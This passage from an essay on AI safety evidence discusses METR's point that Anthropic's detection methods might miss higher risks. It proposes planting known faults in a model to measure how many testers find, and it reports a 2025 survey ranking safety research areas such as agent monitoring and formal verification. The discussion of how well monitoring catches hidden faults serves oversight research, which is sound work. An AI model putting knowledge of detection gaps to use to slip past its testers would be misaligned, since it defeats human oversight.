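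The most serious weakness is the one METR raised about detection. If Anthropic's methods would probably have missed a higher risk, their finding of low risk is weak evidence, much like reviewers' failure for years to find a flaw in SIKE. A cryptographer would ask Anthropic to measure how much its methods miss, for example by planting known faults in a model and counting how many its testers find. Even a good result would only show that the testers can find faults like the planted ones.

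### What researchers expect from proofs

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers which kinds of technical safety work were most promising. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated areas from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress). The survey ranked the 76 areas with enough answers by the product of their two average scores.

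| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 | 9 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 6 | 16 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 | 10 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 | 12 |
| Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 51 | 4 |
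| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 | 11 |

Respondents clearly preferred practical evaluation and monitoring. They considered formal verification fairly important but were close to neutral about whether spending $10 million on it would achieve much. Defences against jailbreaks, which mostly lack proofs, were rated about the same, so the low rank of formal verification doesn't show that researchers trust unproved defences more.

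Respondents disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area. The variance of their ratings was 2.6 for importance and 3.0 for tractability. The variance would be 4 if half had answered 1 and half had answered 5, so these figures suggest two opposed groups more than a shared middling opinion. With only 12 respondents, the margin of error on the average importance rating is nearly one point either way, and a difference of nine places in the ranking means little.

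The survey also ended before AI models could write machine-checked proofs on the scale they reached in 2026. That progress may have made some kinds of verification easier than respondents expected. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their question about two years and $10 million disadvantages slower and more expensive research. They did not ask whether proofs should be a condition of release, and a researcher could consider proofs essential but doubt that anyone could produce them within that time and budget.
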